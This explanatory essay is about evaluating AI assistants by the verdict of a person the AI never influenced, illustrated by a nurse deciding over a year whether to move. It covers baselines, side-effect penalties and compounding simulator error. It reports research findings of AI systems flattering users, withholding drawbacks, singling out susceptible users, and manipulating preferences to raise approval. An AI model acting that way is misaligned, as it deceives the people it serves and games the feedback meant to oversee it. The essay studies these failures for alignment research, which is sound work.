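# Judging AI by what an uninfluenced person would conclude, over long and open-ended interactions

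## What does it mean to judge an AI by an uninfluenced person's verdict?

Developers train AI assistants partly on human approval. People rate the system's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answers more common. Researchers have known for years that a system can earn better ratings by changing the person who gives them, because a rating depends on the rater as well as the answer. One proposed remedy is to score the system by the verdict of someone it never influenced. A *counterfactual evaluator* is any source of verdicts meant to show what a person would have concluded had the AI not influenced them. This remedy is fairly easy to apply to a single answer, but much harder to apply to an interaction that runs to hundreds of turns, or to a year in which somebody decides where to live.

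### How approval can reward changing the approver

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a training loop in which the developer gives a language model a prompt, has it write responses, rates them with a set of reward signals, and adjusts the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. When the ratings come from people, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters often see two responses and pick the better one, and the developer then fits a reward score r to their picks. In the widely used Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers response y to response y′ is σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns the difference in score into a probability.

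A rater's choice of response doesn't show whether they chose it because it was right or because it was pleasant to read. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how this can affect sycophancy, the tendency to endorse what a user believes even when it is false. Let A equal 1 when a response agrees with a user's false belief and 0 when it does not, and let r be the response's reward. Under light training pressure β, the rate of agreement changes by approximately β · Cov(A, r), where the covariance is calculated over the responses the model gave before this training. Agreement therefore rises whenever agreeing responses had a higher average reward than correcting ones. OpenAI encountered this problem in April 2025, when an update to its GPT-4o model added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new version validated doubts and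 urged impulsive actions, and the company began withdrawing it three days later. Its tests on a small group of users had looked good because those users liked the model.

A system that flatters raters exploits them as they already are, but a system can also raise its score by changing them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example in which a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. The first exposure loses the system 100 points because Bob objects to it, but it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who awards 100 points for every later exposure. Over two steps the points cancel, and over three or more, exposure is the best policy for a system scored by Bob's approval at each moment. This result does not depend on any intent to manipulate him. Planning further ahead does not always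 make matters worse, though. Clickbait raises the score over one step but lowers it over many, because users stop trusting the recommendations.

Training can produce such strategies, at least in simulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on the ratings of simulated users. In one setting, a user wondered whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and then acted, and the experience affected the user's later ratings. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead. In a therapy-like setting where only 2% of users rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour, the model learned to recognise those users from their background details and behaved properly with everyone else. The first result depends on the harmful act always leading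 to a pleasant experience, which the researchers call unrealistic. The second is more worrying because it needs only a few susceptible people.

Evidence from real use is weaker but supports the same conclusion. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand had a severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, values or actions received a thumbs-up more often than usual. The paper also describes users who had acted on false beliefs that Claude had validated, most of whom said they still held those beliefs rather than expressing regret. Because these findings come from observing transcripts, they cannot establish what the users would have believed otherwise,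 but they make it hard to treat a user's satisfaction as proof of a good outcome.

### The remedy, and a nurse who moved

Suppose a nurse consults an AI assistant for a year about whether to leave her job and move to another city. She talks to it after bad shifts, has it compare rents, and uses it to rehearse what she will tell her manager. She leaves, and at the end of the year she is glad she did.

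A system trained on approval would score well here. But the nurse's gladness doesn't show whether or how the assistant influenced her. It may have helped her notice something she had wanted for a long time. Or it may have taught her, a little each week, to see every bad shift as proof that she had to leave, and later to see every pleasant evening in the new city as proof that she was right to go. She might also have moved even if she had never used the assistant.

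The remedy is to get the verdict from a source the assistant has not influenced, either a simulator or a held-out evaluator. A *simulator* is a model, today usually a language model, that predicts what a particular person or type of person would say, do or judge. A developer could give it what the nurse wrote before her first conversation with the assistant and ask what she, as she was then, would think of the move. A *held-out evaluator* is a real person who judges the results but took no part in the interaction, such as another nurse who reads an account of the year. The simulator may predict the nurse's verdict wrongly. Using a held-out evaluator avoids relying on a prediction, but the verdict is then someone else's rather than the nurse's.

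A little notation makes the target exact. Let θₜ stand for the nurse's state of mind at time t, which Carroll and colleagues take to include her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects her evaluations. Let x be an outcome, and V(θ, x) the verdict that a person in state θ gives on it. Mark the history with the AI by (1) and the history without it by (0). Then:

- V(θₜ(1), x(1)) is the influenced nurse's verdict on the life she now has, which is what approval training collects.
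- V(θₜ(0), x(1)) is the verdict on that same life from the nurse as she would have been without the assistant, which is what the remedy calls for.

The change from θ₀ to θₜ(0) is her *own drift*, which would have happened anyway. The difference between θₜ(0) and θₜ(1) is *induced change*, which the AI caused. One could also use θ₀, the nurse as she was at the start, as the judge. The version of the person with whom the influenced one is compared is the *baseline*, and the choice of baseline is itself contested.

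### Why nobody observes the missing verdict

Statisticians call θₜ(1) and θₜ(0) potential outcomes, meaning the values one quantity would take under each of two treatments. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) applies the same reasoning to decisions made with AI help. In this sense, an AI causes a clinician to miss a cancer on a scan if she would have found it had she not used the AI in that instance. A record of right and wrong diagnoses does not show whether she would have missed it anyway.

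Each person lives only one of the two histories. The nurse either consulted the assistant that year or she did not, and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. The standard way to address this problem is a randomised trial, in which an experimenter randomly assigns access to the assistant. This makes the two groups alike on average beforehand, so the difference between their averages afterwards estimates the average effect of access.

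This solves only part of the problem. The average effect can be zero even if the assistant talks some nurses into leaving and an equal number into staying. The control group also judges the wrong outcome, because nurses without the assistant can report only V(θₜ(0), x(0)), their verdict on their own year. To learn what they think of x(1), the experimenter has to show them the life of someone who did use the assistant, which makes them held-out evaluators.

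A randomised trial can show how much an AI changed people, but someone still has to judge whether the change was for the better. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) draws on one such trial, of an AI agent that helps people reflect. Participants with the agent scored slightly higher on career flexibility and, a month later, on how broadly they were exploring careers, with standardised differences of .06 and .13. The trial report rightly presents both results without interpreting them as good or bad for the users.

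### Where the proposal came from

An early version of this idea was more about saving human attention than preventing manipulation. The Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023), a web summary of a $50,000 grant to the researcher Paul Christiano, describes a system whose behaviour depends on what a human operator would have done if involved, an idea that predates the page. In Christiano's scheme, a system that needs human feedback first flips a coin with perhaps a one in 100,000 chance of heads. On heads, it consults a person, who can take as long as they like. On tails, it predicts the feedback that person would have given and acts on the prediction. The rare real consultations provide feedback to check the predictions against. A follow-up post, *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, argued that the analysis carries over more or less directly to ordinary supervised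 learning, where people also label some cases and a model predicts the labels for the rest. The scheme is much easier to apply to purchase orders than to a year of someone's life.

Stuart Armstrong's work made manipulation the central concern. In the running example of *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020), a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and banking is the easier way to earn reward. If the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the child determines the answer by choosing whom to ask, and learns nothing. A learning process is *uninfluenceable* when facts about the environment fix the right reward function, so that the learner's actions can reveal it but not change it. For example, an agent told to maximise the reward that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago cannot change its goal, but an agent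 told to maximise whatever reward the envelope will contain in an hour can write the note itself. The agent loses this influence if the instruction instead refers to what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the idea in a grid of twelve squares. Both parents were certain to say "doctor" if asked. An ordinary agent avoided asking either of them and went for the money, expecting 4.9 points but earning −0.1 by the correct standard. An agent scored by what the mother would have said went to the stethoscope and earned 0.9. This test leaves out the hard part, because the second agent already knew the mother's answer.

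*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gives a general form of the proposal. The designer picks a fixed policy that should exert very little influence on the user. The system predicts which reward function the user would have given it under that policy, then uses that function to score the actual outcomes. This is almost exactly V(θₜ(0), x(1)). Under stated assumptions, the only incentive left is to make the user's real feedback more informative about the hypothetical feedback, which is mostly welcome, though it could extend to interrogating the user by force. The system must also be able to learn how users arrive at their feedback, and the same causal mechanisms must operate in the real and imagined histories. These are strong assumptions to make about a person's mind over a year.

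A recent paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), uses the same device. It proposes an AI that makes predictions and pursues no goals, and suggests asking for those predictions under the assumption that the AI's output has no effect on the world. It warns that if this assumption flatly contradicts the data the AI learned from, the probability is undefined and any answer can pass as valid.

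### One reply and one year

Early in the year, the nurse might ask whether her licence is valid in the other city. Without the assistant she would have looked up the rule, so the counterfactual is easy to state here. Any other nurse can judge the reply in a minute.

A single conversation about a single decision is nearly as tractable. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants talked to an AI or a human adviser, then decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. The outcome was a sum of money, fixed within the session, and neither kind of adviser changed it. By contrast, in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), a trial by Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues with 2,302 people in the UK, 75% of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes reported following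 its advice. The two results are compatible because the questions differed, and one study measured what people did with money while the other relied on their own reports. A person can also follow advice to do what she was going to do anyway. People don't accept everything an AI tells them, either. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which few participants adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications.

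The nurse's case differs from these in its *horizon*, the length of the interaction being judged, measured in turns or calendar time. Three things grow with the horizon. The first is the number of steps a simulator must predict. If the nurse talks to the assistant three times a week, with ten exchanges each time, they have 1,560 exchanges over the year. A simulator playing her predicts each reply from a history that already includes its own mistakes, so one error can lead to others (*compounding error*).

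A longer interaction also gives her more time to change for reasons unrelated to the AI. Over twelve months without any assistant, she might get a new manager, a friend might leave or a parent might fall ill, and she would not end the year with the same opinions. A before-and-after comparison therefore measures mostly the AI's effect after one reply, but after a year it also includes the effects of everything else that happened to her.

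Finally, a judge needs more context. At 200 words an exchange, the transcript runs to 312,000 words, and it leaves out the shifts, the flat and the phone calls with her sister. A held-out evaluator who reads only a summary may miss what made the move wise or foolish. Reading the whole transcript, though, means spending days with the assistant's side of the argument, which makes the evaluator less clearly uninfluenced.

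## Which version of the person should serve as the baseline?

How much the assistant changed the nurse depends on which version of her is the baseline. Suppose that on a scale from 0 to 100, her wish to leave her job starts the year at 40. Without any assistant, a new manager and a friend's departure would have raised it to 50. The assistant adds half a point every week, or 26 points over 52 weeks, so she ends at 76. A more neutral assistant, which looked up rents and licensing rules but never commented on her job, would have left her at 56. If these effects add up and last, the assistant changed her by 36 points compared with her starting self, 26 compared with having no assistant, and 20 compared with having the neutral one.

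| Baseline | Her score in that version | Change attributed to the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse at the start of the year | 40 | 36 |
| The nurse who never had the AI | 50 | 26 |
| The nurse with a neutral AI | 56 | 20 |
| The nurse who had the AI until the last week (a stepwise baseline) | 75.5 | 0.5 |

These versions would also judge the move differently. The nurse at 40 might well oppose it, while the nurse who skipped only the last week would agree with the real nurse about almost everything.

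In 2024, Carroll and colleagues defined influence using the person who never had the AI as the baseline. Under their definition, a system influences someone if it makes any of the paths her preferences could take more or less likely than it would be with a system that does nothing.

### The parallel with side effects

Researchers faced a similar choice when they tried to stop artificial agents from causing needless damage, such as breaking a vase on the way to a goal. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at every step, so that it receives

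r − β · d(s, s′)

where r is the reward for the task, s is the current state of the world, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far s has moved from s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty. They compare three baselines, and each has a counterpart for people.

The *starting-state baseline* is the world as it was when the agent began, like the nurse in January. It treats every later change as the agent's doing. In *Conservative Agency* (2019), Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli point out that it can penalise the agent even for the movement of a clock's hands. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer and the agent only has to walk past. Eating the dish is irreversible, so under two of the three measures of d they tried, the agent took the dish off the belt. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review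 of this research, sets the baseline aside because of such interference.

With this baseline, the nurse's ordinary learning counts as harm. Suppose a developer allowed five points of change a year. An assistant that had no effect on her would fail, because she would have moved ten points anyway, while one that kept her at 40 by talking her out of everything she learned that year would get a perfect score.

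The *inaction baseline* is the world as it would have been had the agent never acted, like the nurse without the assistant. It does not penalize the agent for changes that would have happened anyway, but it can lead an agent to undo its own good work. In another test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it reached the end and broke. Because the vase breaks in the baseline, the agent was penalized for as long as the vase stayed whole. Most versions of the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. A similar penalty could lead an assistant to teach the nurse how to read a tenancy agreement and later confuse her about it.

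That incentive arises only if the developer penalises the difference during training. Either way, the baseline is hard to estimate. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a test environment for side effects, samples many possible outcomes of inaction because its world is chaotic, and a year of a person's life is at least as hard to predict.

Turner and colleagues introduced the *stepwise inaction baseline* to remove the incentive to undo. At each step, they compare the agent's action with doing nothing at that moment and take everything before it as given. The agent is penalized once for each effect, and in the vase test no version with this baseline put the vase back. For the nurse, the comparison is between this week with the assistant and this week without it. This comparison is by far the easiest to estimate, since a trial could withhold the assistant in randomly chosen weeks.

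A plain stepwise comparison misses delayed effects, though. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole when the comparison takes place, and by the time it breaks, the baseline includes the broken vase too. Krakovna and colleagues fix this by simulating both branches forward with no further action and comparing the two futures.

Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. In their example, a car on a winding road crashes if its driver does nothing, so a driving agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. A nurse who has relied on an assistant for forty weeks may have a bad week without it, and almost anything it tells her will look good by comparison.

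Researchers still build on this approach. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) penalizes an action according to its distance from a baseline action, and adjusts the penalty's weight during operation to control how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. A guarantee about that rate would help the nurse only if someone counted a half-point shift as undesirable.

### How slow influence passes a weekly limit

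Suppose the developer allows the assistant one point of influence a week and checks this with a stepwise baseline. The assistant moves the nurse half a point each week, so it passes every check, but after 52 weeks it has moved her 0.5 × 52 = 26 points. Simulating each week's effect forward does not help, because the simulation correctly shows a lasting shift of half a point, which is still under the limit. The stepwise nurse is also a poor judge, because by the last week she has already been moved 25.5 of the 26 points.

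A penalty works somewhat better than a limit here. An agent penalized β for each point of influence loses 26β over the year, however slowly it proceeds. But it will still go ahead whenever it gains more than 0.5β from half a point of influence, and the penalty per point stays the same as the influence accumulates.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose limits that catch slow influence. Let Δ(t) be the distance at time t between the person's expected preferences under the AI and her expected preferences under a baseline policy, some other rule for choosing actions. They require Δ(t) to stay at or below a maximum δ at every t, and its sum over the whole period to stay within a budget B.

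They describe δ as a limit on the size of a single step, but they define Δ(t) as the whole gap that has built up by time t. With δ set to one point and the nurse without the AI as the baseline, the assistant would break the limit in week 3, when the gap reaches 1.5. The budget is stricter than it looks, because the sum counts a lasting change again every week. Over the nurse's year, the sum is 0.5 × (1 + 2 + … + 52) = 689. A single half-point lesson in week 1 that stayed with her would add 26 to the sum. Turner and colleagues designed the stepwise baseline partly to avoid this repeated counting. A simpler rule would limit the gap without summing it over time.

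Either way, someone has to estimate what the nurse would have been like after a year without the assistant. A stepwise baseline needs only a one-week estimate, but it misses slow influence. To catch slow influence, the baseline has to go back to the beginning, and the estimate becomes less certain with every week.

### A random recommender as the neutral AI

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) is an early formal treatment of the problem for systems that choose what people see online. It represents a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers, the vector uₜ, and each item of content as a vector x of the same length. The item's value to the user is the dot product x · uₜ, which is higher when the item matches the user's preferences better. The recommender shows a selection, the user picks an item xₜ, and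 the experience may change the user's preferences to uₜ₊₁.

The paper doesn't try to define bad changes. It names a few changes that seem safe and measures how far the actual ones depart from them. If wₜ stands for the preferences the user would have had under a safe shift, the distance is

D = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · wₜ]

where E is an average over chance. Both terms concern the items the user chose from what the recommender showed. The first term is their value to the influenced user and the second is their value to the safe version. If the safe version is the user without the AI, this is V(θₜ(1), x(1)) − V(θₜ(0), x(1)) in the notation of the previous section. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because it is negative whenever the safe version likes the items more.

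The paper uses two safe versions. One is the user's initial preferences u₀, a choice it calls very crude. The other is the *natural preference shift* nₜ, meaning the preferences the user would develop with a recommender that picks at random. Subtracting a multiple of each distance from engagement, and rescaling, gives a penalised objective. The recommender then maximises the expected total over time of

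xₜ · uₜ + ν₁(xₜ · u₀) + ν₂(xₜ · nₜ)

where ν₁ and ν₂ are weights. In the experiments all three terms counted equally, so the recommender did best with items that the current, initial and natural versions of the user would all value.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, because nobody can observe a real user's preferences directly. They generated 10,000 ten-step trajectories, and used 7,500 to train a model of how users respond and 2,500 to check it. By design, users with certain preferences chose more predictably, so a recommender could raise engagement by manipulating users toward those preferences.

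For the main comparison, they trained recommenders directly on the simulated users by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward, and averaged the results over 1,000 trajectories. The unpenalised recommender scored 7.49 on engagement, but only −0.08 by the users' initial preferences and −1.09 by their natural-shift preferences. The penalised one scored 5.28, 6.21 and 4.57 on the same three measures. The penalty therefore reduced the gap between engagement, which reflects the influenced users' valuation, and the natural-shift score from 8.58 to 0.71. It also lowered engagement by about 30%, which the paper describes as slight.

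Carroll and colleagues trained the penalised recommender on the same scores they used to assess it, so its better safety scores are unsurprising. The results with the learned user model are more informative, because a real platform would have to rely on such a model. The model estimated the unpenalised recommender's natural-shift score at 2.05, when the true figure was −1.09. It still ranked the penalised recommender higher, at 3.88, but it made a harmful system look good, only less so than the penalised one. This error arose over only ten steps, with users whom no earlier recommender had shaped.

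A random recommender also differs from no recommender, and the paper presents it only as an approximation. Ideally, the baseline would be a user who could see and take in all the available content and choose freely. Random selection removes the recommender's objective, but it still determines what the user sees, which depends on what the catalogue contains. In the simulation, preferences also drifted under random selection, towards the region opposite the one reinforcement learning pushed them to. People without a recommender would search, ask a friend or go outside. Likewise, random career advice from an assistant would be a new influence on the nurse.

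A neutral AI can still be the right comparison when the question is which assistant to offer. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the baseline might be a human tutor. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, and measures changes in belief and behaviour against a control condition, so the size of the effect depends partly on what the control group received. Developers who compare each new assistant with the previous one face the problem of slow influence again, because each version could move users slightly further than the last and still pass.

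When many people use the same AI, a baseline "without the AI" could mean removing it from one person's life or from everyone's, and an evaluator has to decide which. If the nurse's sister and manager both consult the assistant, it can influence her through them even in a year when she never opens it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the study of changing preferences from one user to a population, and examines how the strength of alignment interacts with social structure and a changing environment.

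### Removing the incentive to influence

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, use a baseline to remove the AI's incentive to change a person, rather than to limit how much it changes them. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to harm through deliberate action. A person's preferences are a typical case. To score an action, they first estimate how the delicate part would develop under a default action. They then calculate what the real action would earn if the delicate part developed that way, which excludes any reward that depends on changing the person.

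In the paper's illustration, an agent earns a reward for reaching an ice cream before it melts, and a person is standing on the short path. Taking the long path earns 1 point. Pushing the person into the river and taking the short path earns 10, so an ordinary agent pushes. Under the path-specific score, the person counts as staying on the short path whatever the agent does, so the short path is worth nothing and the agent takes the long one.

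The method still needs a baseline, which can be a trusted policy, a rule for how the delicate part usually changes, or a fixed state. Farquhar and colleagues tried all three in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. All three slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even a random recommender caused some drift, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. The method is safe only if unintended influence is unlikely to do harm, a condition Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They also note that experiments cannot identify these path-specific effects beyond a single step without further assumptions.

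The nurse's case probably doesn't meet the stability condition. With her preferences as they are, she already approves of an assistant that agrees with her after every bad shift. Removing any reward that comes through changing her preferences would leave the reward for agreeing in place, and a year of agreement may change her anyway.

### Eight ways to choose the judge

In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing which of a person's changing preferences to use when judging an AI. They used small examples, like the one about Bob and the conspiracy theories, and assumed that the designer knows exactly how the AI would affect the person's preferences.

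| Notion of alignment | Whose preferences judge | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards moving her to preferences that are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores her earlier objections, so manipulation can pay at once |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Locks those preferences in, and can still reward influence |
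| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had at each moment without the AI | Gives up on improving them, and can still reward unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, provided the AI leaves their development unchanged | Often permits little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, with no weight on the future | Permits quick influence such as clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
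| Privileged reward | One set that the designer declares correct | Requires a contested choice, and can still reward influence away from that set |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

The natural shifts reward is essentially the previous section's remedy written as a training objective, so its fault matters here. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has a great ambition to be a poet but does not pursue it. If his assistant motivated him to pursue it, he would hate the life and rate it at −10 at every step. Without that influence, Derek would keep his ambition and so would approve of the poet's life, even though living it would make him miserable. An assistant scored by this uninfluenced judgment would push him into poetry and keep him there.

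Using the initial preferences has a similar fault. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the designer records his preferences, the best policy by that record is to keep showing him conspiracy theories, and to draw him back in if he recovers. Updating the record from time to time may not help, because Bob will ask for more conspiracy theories.

ParetoUD (Pareto-efficient unambiguous desirability) guards against both outcomes. A policy must pass two tests to qualify. First, every version of the person that could come about must rate it at least as highly as inaction. Second, no other policy that passes the first test can be better for one version and at least as good for all the rest. In Bob's case only inaction qualifies, because the original Bob objects to any exposure. Kanwal and Tran expect the rule to often lead to inaction in practice too.

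Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight notions either risks causing unwanted influence or is too cautious. Their examples prove that each notion can fail, but can't show how often it would fail with real people. The paper also points out that the same numbers can describe good or bad influence, depending on the story that goes with them, and this problem is harder to avoid. If one replaces the conspiracy theories with piano lessons that Bob dislikes at first and later loves, the mathematics stays the same, but the influence looks like good teaching.

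Researchers have therefore gone on to ask which changes should count. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that an AI should follow some changes in a person's moral preferences, such as those that leave her with well-formed views, and may need to ignore others. Telling them apart requires knowing what caused the change. Kanwal and Tran add that a baseline without intervention is inadequate when a person is already on a harmful course, as with addiction. If the nurse would have spent the year sliding into burnout without the assistant, that version of her may be a worse judge of the move than the one who had its help.

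In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) think it is unclear what alignment with a person means once her preferences change. They make the more radical proposal that an assistant should instead meet standards for good assistants that the people affected have agreed on. Such standards might forbid hiding the drawbacks of a move, and a reader could check the transcript for this without imagining another version of the nurse. But an assistant could be honest and pleasant in every conversation and still shift her by half a point a week. A reader would struggle to see that in any single transcript and would need a comparison covering the whole year.

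## How fast can a simulated person's errors grow from turn to turn?

A comparison covering the nurse's whole year needs an account of the year she would have had without the AI's influence. If a simulator produces that account turn by turn, a small error rate per turn can compound into a large error by the end of the year. How large depends on whether the simulated conversation recovers after a mistake and whether the simulator is capable of matching her exactly.

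### How one wrong reply leads to others

*Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (2025) writes a conversation of n turns as Cₙ = {u₁, a₁, …, uₙ, aₙ}, where each u is a message from the simulated user and each a is the assistant's answer. The simulator generates message uᵢ from the history Cᵢ₋₁. One turn therefore runs as follows:

1. The simulator takes in the history and predicts what the nurse would write next.
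2. The predicted message becomes part of the history.
3. The assistant answers that message, and its answer joins the history too.
4. The simulator predicts the next message from this longer history.

Suppose that after a bad shift the real nurse would have written that her feet hurt, but the simulator writes that she can't go on like this. The assistant asks whether she has thought of leaving, and the simulator has her reply with the name of a city she could move to. Each step is a reasonable continuation of the one before. But the real nurse might never have had this conversation, so her own messages give little evidence of how she would have continued it.

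Simulating her year without the assistant involves the same loop, with events in place of the assistant's answers. If the simulator wrongly predicts that she quarrels with the new manager in March, it bases its predictions for April on that quarrel.

Researchers encountered this problem long before language models, in *imitation learning*, which trains a system to copy an expert's actions from recordings. Recordings of a careful driver give a car very few examples of how to get back from the edge of the road, because the driver seldom goes there. Here, the nurse is the expert and the simulator is the learner.

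### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved the classic result about how such errors grow. Let ε be the probability that the learner acts differently from the expert in the situations the expert meets, averaged over T steps, and let each step cost at most 1. The chance that the learner makes any error at all is then at most εT. Whatever happens after the first error, the whole run can't cost more than T. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

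εT × T = εT².

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives a more exact version of the reasoning. With a constant error rate ε, the first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). A learner that never recovers then errs on all T − t + 1 steps from t onward. Summed over all t, the expected number of errors is at most T or εT², whichever is smaller.

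The table shows the results for ε = 0.01, or one wrong reply in a hundred. The last row covers the nurse's year of 1,560 exchanges.

| Turns | Chance of no error | Expected wrong turns if errors do not spread | Expected wrong turns if the first error ruins the rest | Bound εT² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100 | 37% | 1 | 37 | 100 |
| 1,560 | about 1 in 6 million | 15.6 | 1,461 | 24,336 |

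The bound is somewhat useful over 10 turns. Over 100 turns it equals the highest possible loss, so it guarantees nothing, and over the year it far exceeds the maximum.

Assuming an error rate of 1% is not pessimistic. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents can ask a simulated user for help with a task, reports that a manual review found 4 of 312 simulated replies incorrect, or 1.3%. The reviewers asked whether a human with the same information would respond similarly, which is a much easier standard to meet than matching what one particular nurse would say about her job.

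The bound describes a worst case, but some problems come close to it. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a system predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. The expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2.

This happens in a chain of yes-or-no answers where one slip reverses all the later answers until another slip reverses them back. At ε = 0.01, such a chain has about 29 wrong answers in 100 steps and about 756 in 1,560 steps, which is hardly better than tossing a coin.

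Rajaraman and colleagues point out that the example Ross and Bagnell built for their bound is weaker than it looks, because ordinary copying solves it perfectly after one demonstration. They construct a harder case in which no learner can reliably keep the extra cost below about |S|T²/N, where |S| is the number of distinct situations and N is the number of recorded episodes. Taken literally, this makes simulating conversations hopeless, since almost every history is a new situation and the nurse supplies only one year of data. But people don't behave arbitrarily in each new situation. A nurse who dislikes night shifts in one conversation will probably dislike them in the next, and simulators rely on such regularities.

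Errors can also grow faster than quadratically. The classic bound counts each step as right or wrong, but many errors vary in size. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) shows that a robot's imitation error can grow as fast as 2^T. If the simulator's estimate of the nurse's wish to leave were off by a tenth of a point on the 100-point scale, and that error doubled every turn, it would exceed the whole scale after ten turns. Nothing suggests that people's opinions usually behave like this, but a tiny average error on real histories does not rule it out.

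### When errors wash out

Many mistakes in conversation have little lasting effect. If the simulated nurse asks about rents on a day when the real one would have asked about her licence, both will probably have asked both questions by the end of the week. But if the simulated nurse resigns in April and the real one doesn't, their lives may remain different from then on.

Ross and colleagues measure this with a number u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can get back to familiar situations within a few steps, u stays small however long the task lasts. Later papers call this property *recoverability*. The extra cost is then at most

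uεT,

which grows in proportion to T rather than T². With u = 2 and ε = 0.01, it is 2 over 100 turns and about 31 over the nurse's year. If a single mistake can spoil everything that follows, u is itself about as large as T and the quadratic bound returns. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *How to Guide Your Learner*, warn that the condition often fails in risky settings, where one bad action can be very costly. A decision to leave a job is closer to those settings than small talk is.

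In this formula, ε is the error rate in the situations the *learner* reaches, including those it reaches by mistake. The second requirement is therefore that the simulator must predict when the real nurse would have corrected a misunderstanding, even in a conversation unlike any she had.

*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) examines what happens after an error enters a robot's sequence of actions, and concludes that standard imitation does not reliably teach recovery. It found few states in which the error clearly shrank, and growth was common among the states where the rate was clear. The growth levelled off over longer windows, so extrapolating from the initial rate would overstate the eventual error. The paper recommends deliberately exposing the learner to deviations. Conversation has an advantage over a robot arm because either speaker can say "that's not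 what I meant", but a simulator still has to predict when the simulated person would say it.

### Asking the expert along the way

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a method called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to slow the growth of errors. The learner first trains on recordings of the expert. It then acts for itself, and the expert says what they would have done in each situation it reached. The researchers add these answers to the recordings, retrain the learner on all the data, and repeat. After enough rounds, the training data show how the expert would respond to the learner's own mistakes. DAgger outperformed earlier approaches in tests on steering a car in the racing game Super Tux Kart and playing Super Mario Bros.

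DAgger can achieve the smaller bound, uεT, if mistakes are recoverable, but it may not help if they aren't. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that even a learner that can question the expert throughout training cannot do better than T² growth in the worst case, because it will still reach situations it never asked about. Liu and colleagues propose a variant that doesn't need recoverability, in which the expert takes control only when the learner's next action would be much worse than the expert's own. Under a condition on how bad the learner's actions tend to be, this variant also reduces the growth to roughly T.

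All these methods need an expert who can answer, and for a counterfactual evaluator that expert is the nurse without the assistant's influence. If she has used the assistant since January, then by July she can still say what she would do in a situation the simulator has reached, but her answer will come after six months of influence. If she has never used it, she can describe her own July but not the simulated one, and reading any conversations with the assistant in the simulated history could influence her.

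The developer could question her before her first conversation. She might continue a few simulated exchanges on the first day, and her answers would help with the opening turns. But for exchanges set in a simulated November, she would have to predict her own future self, which is the same problem the simulator faces. Christiano's coin-flip scheme has the same limit, because its occasional real consultations keep the predictions accurate only while the right person is still available to consult.

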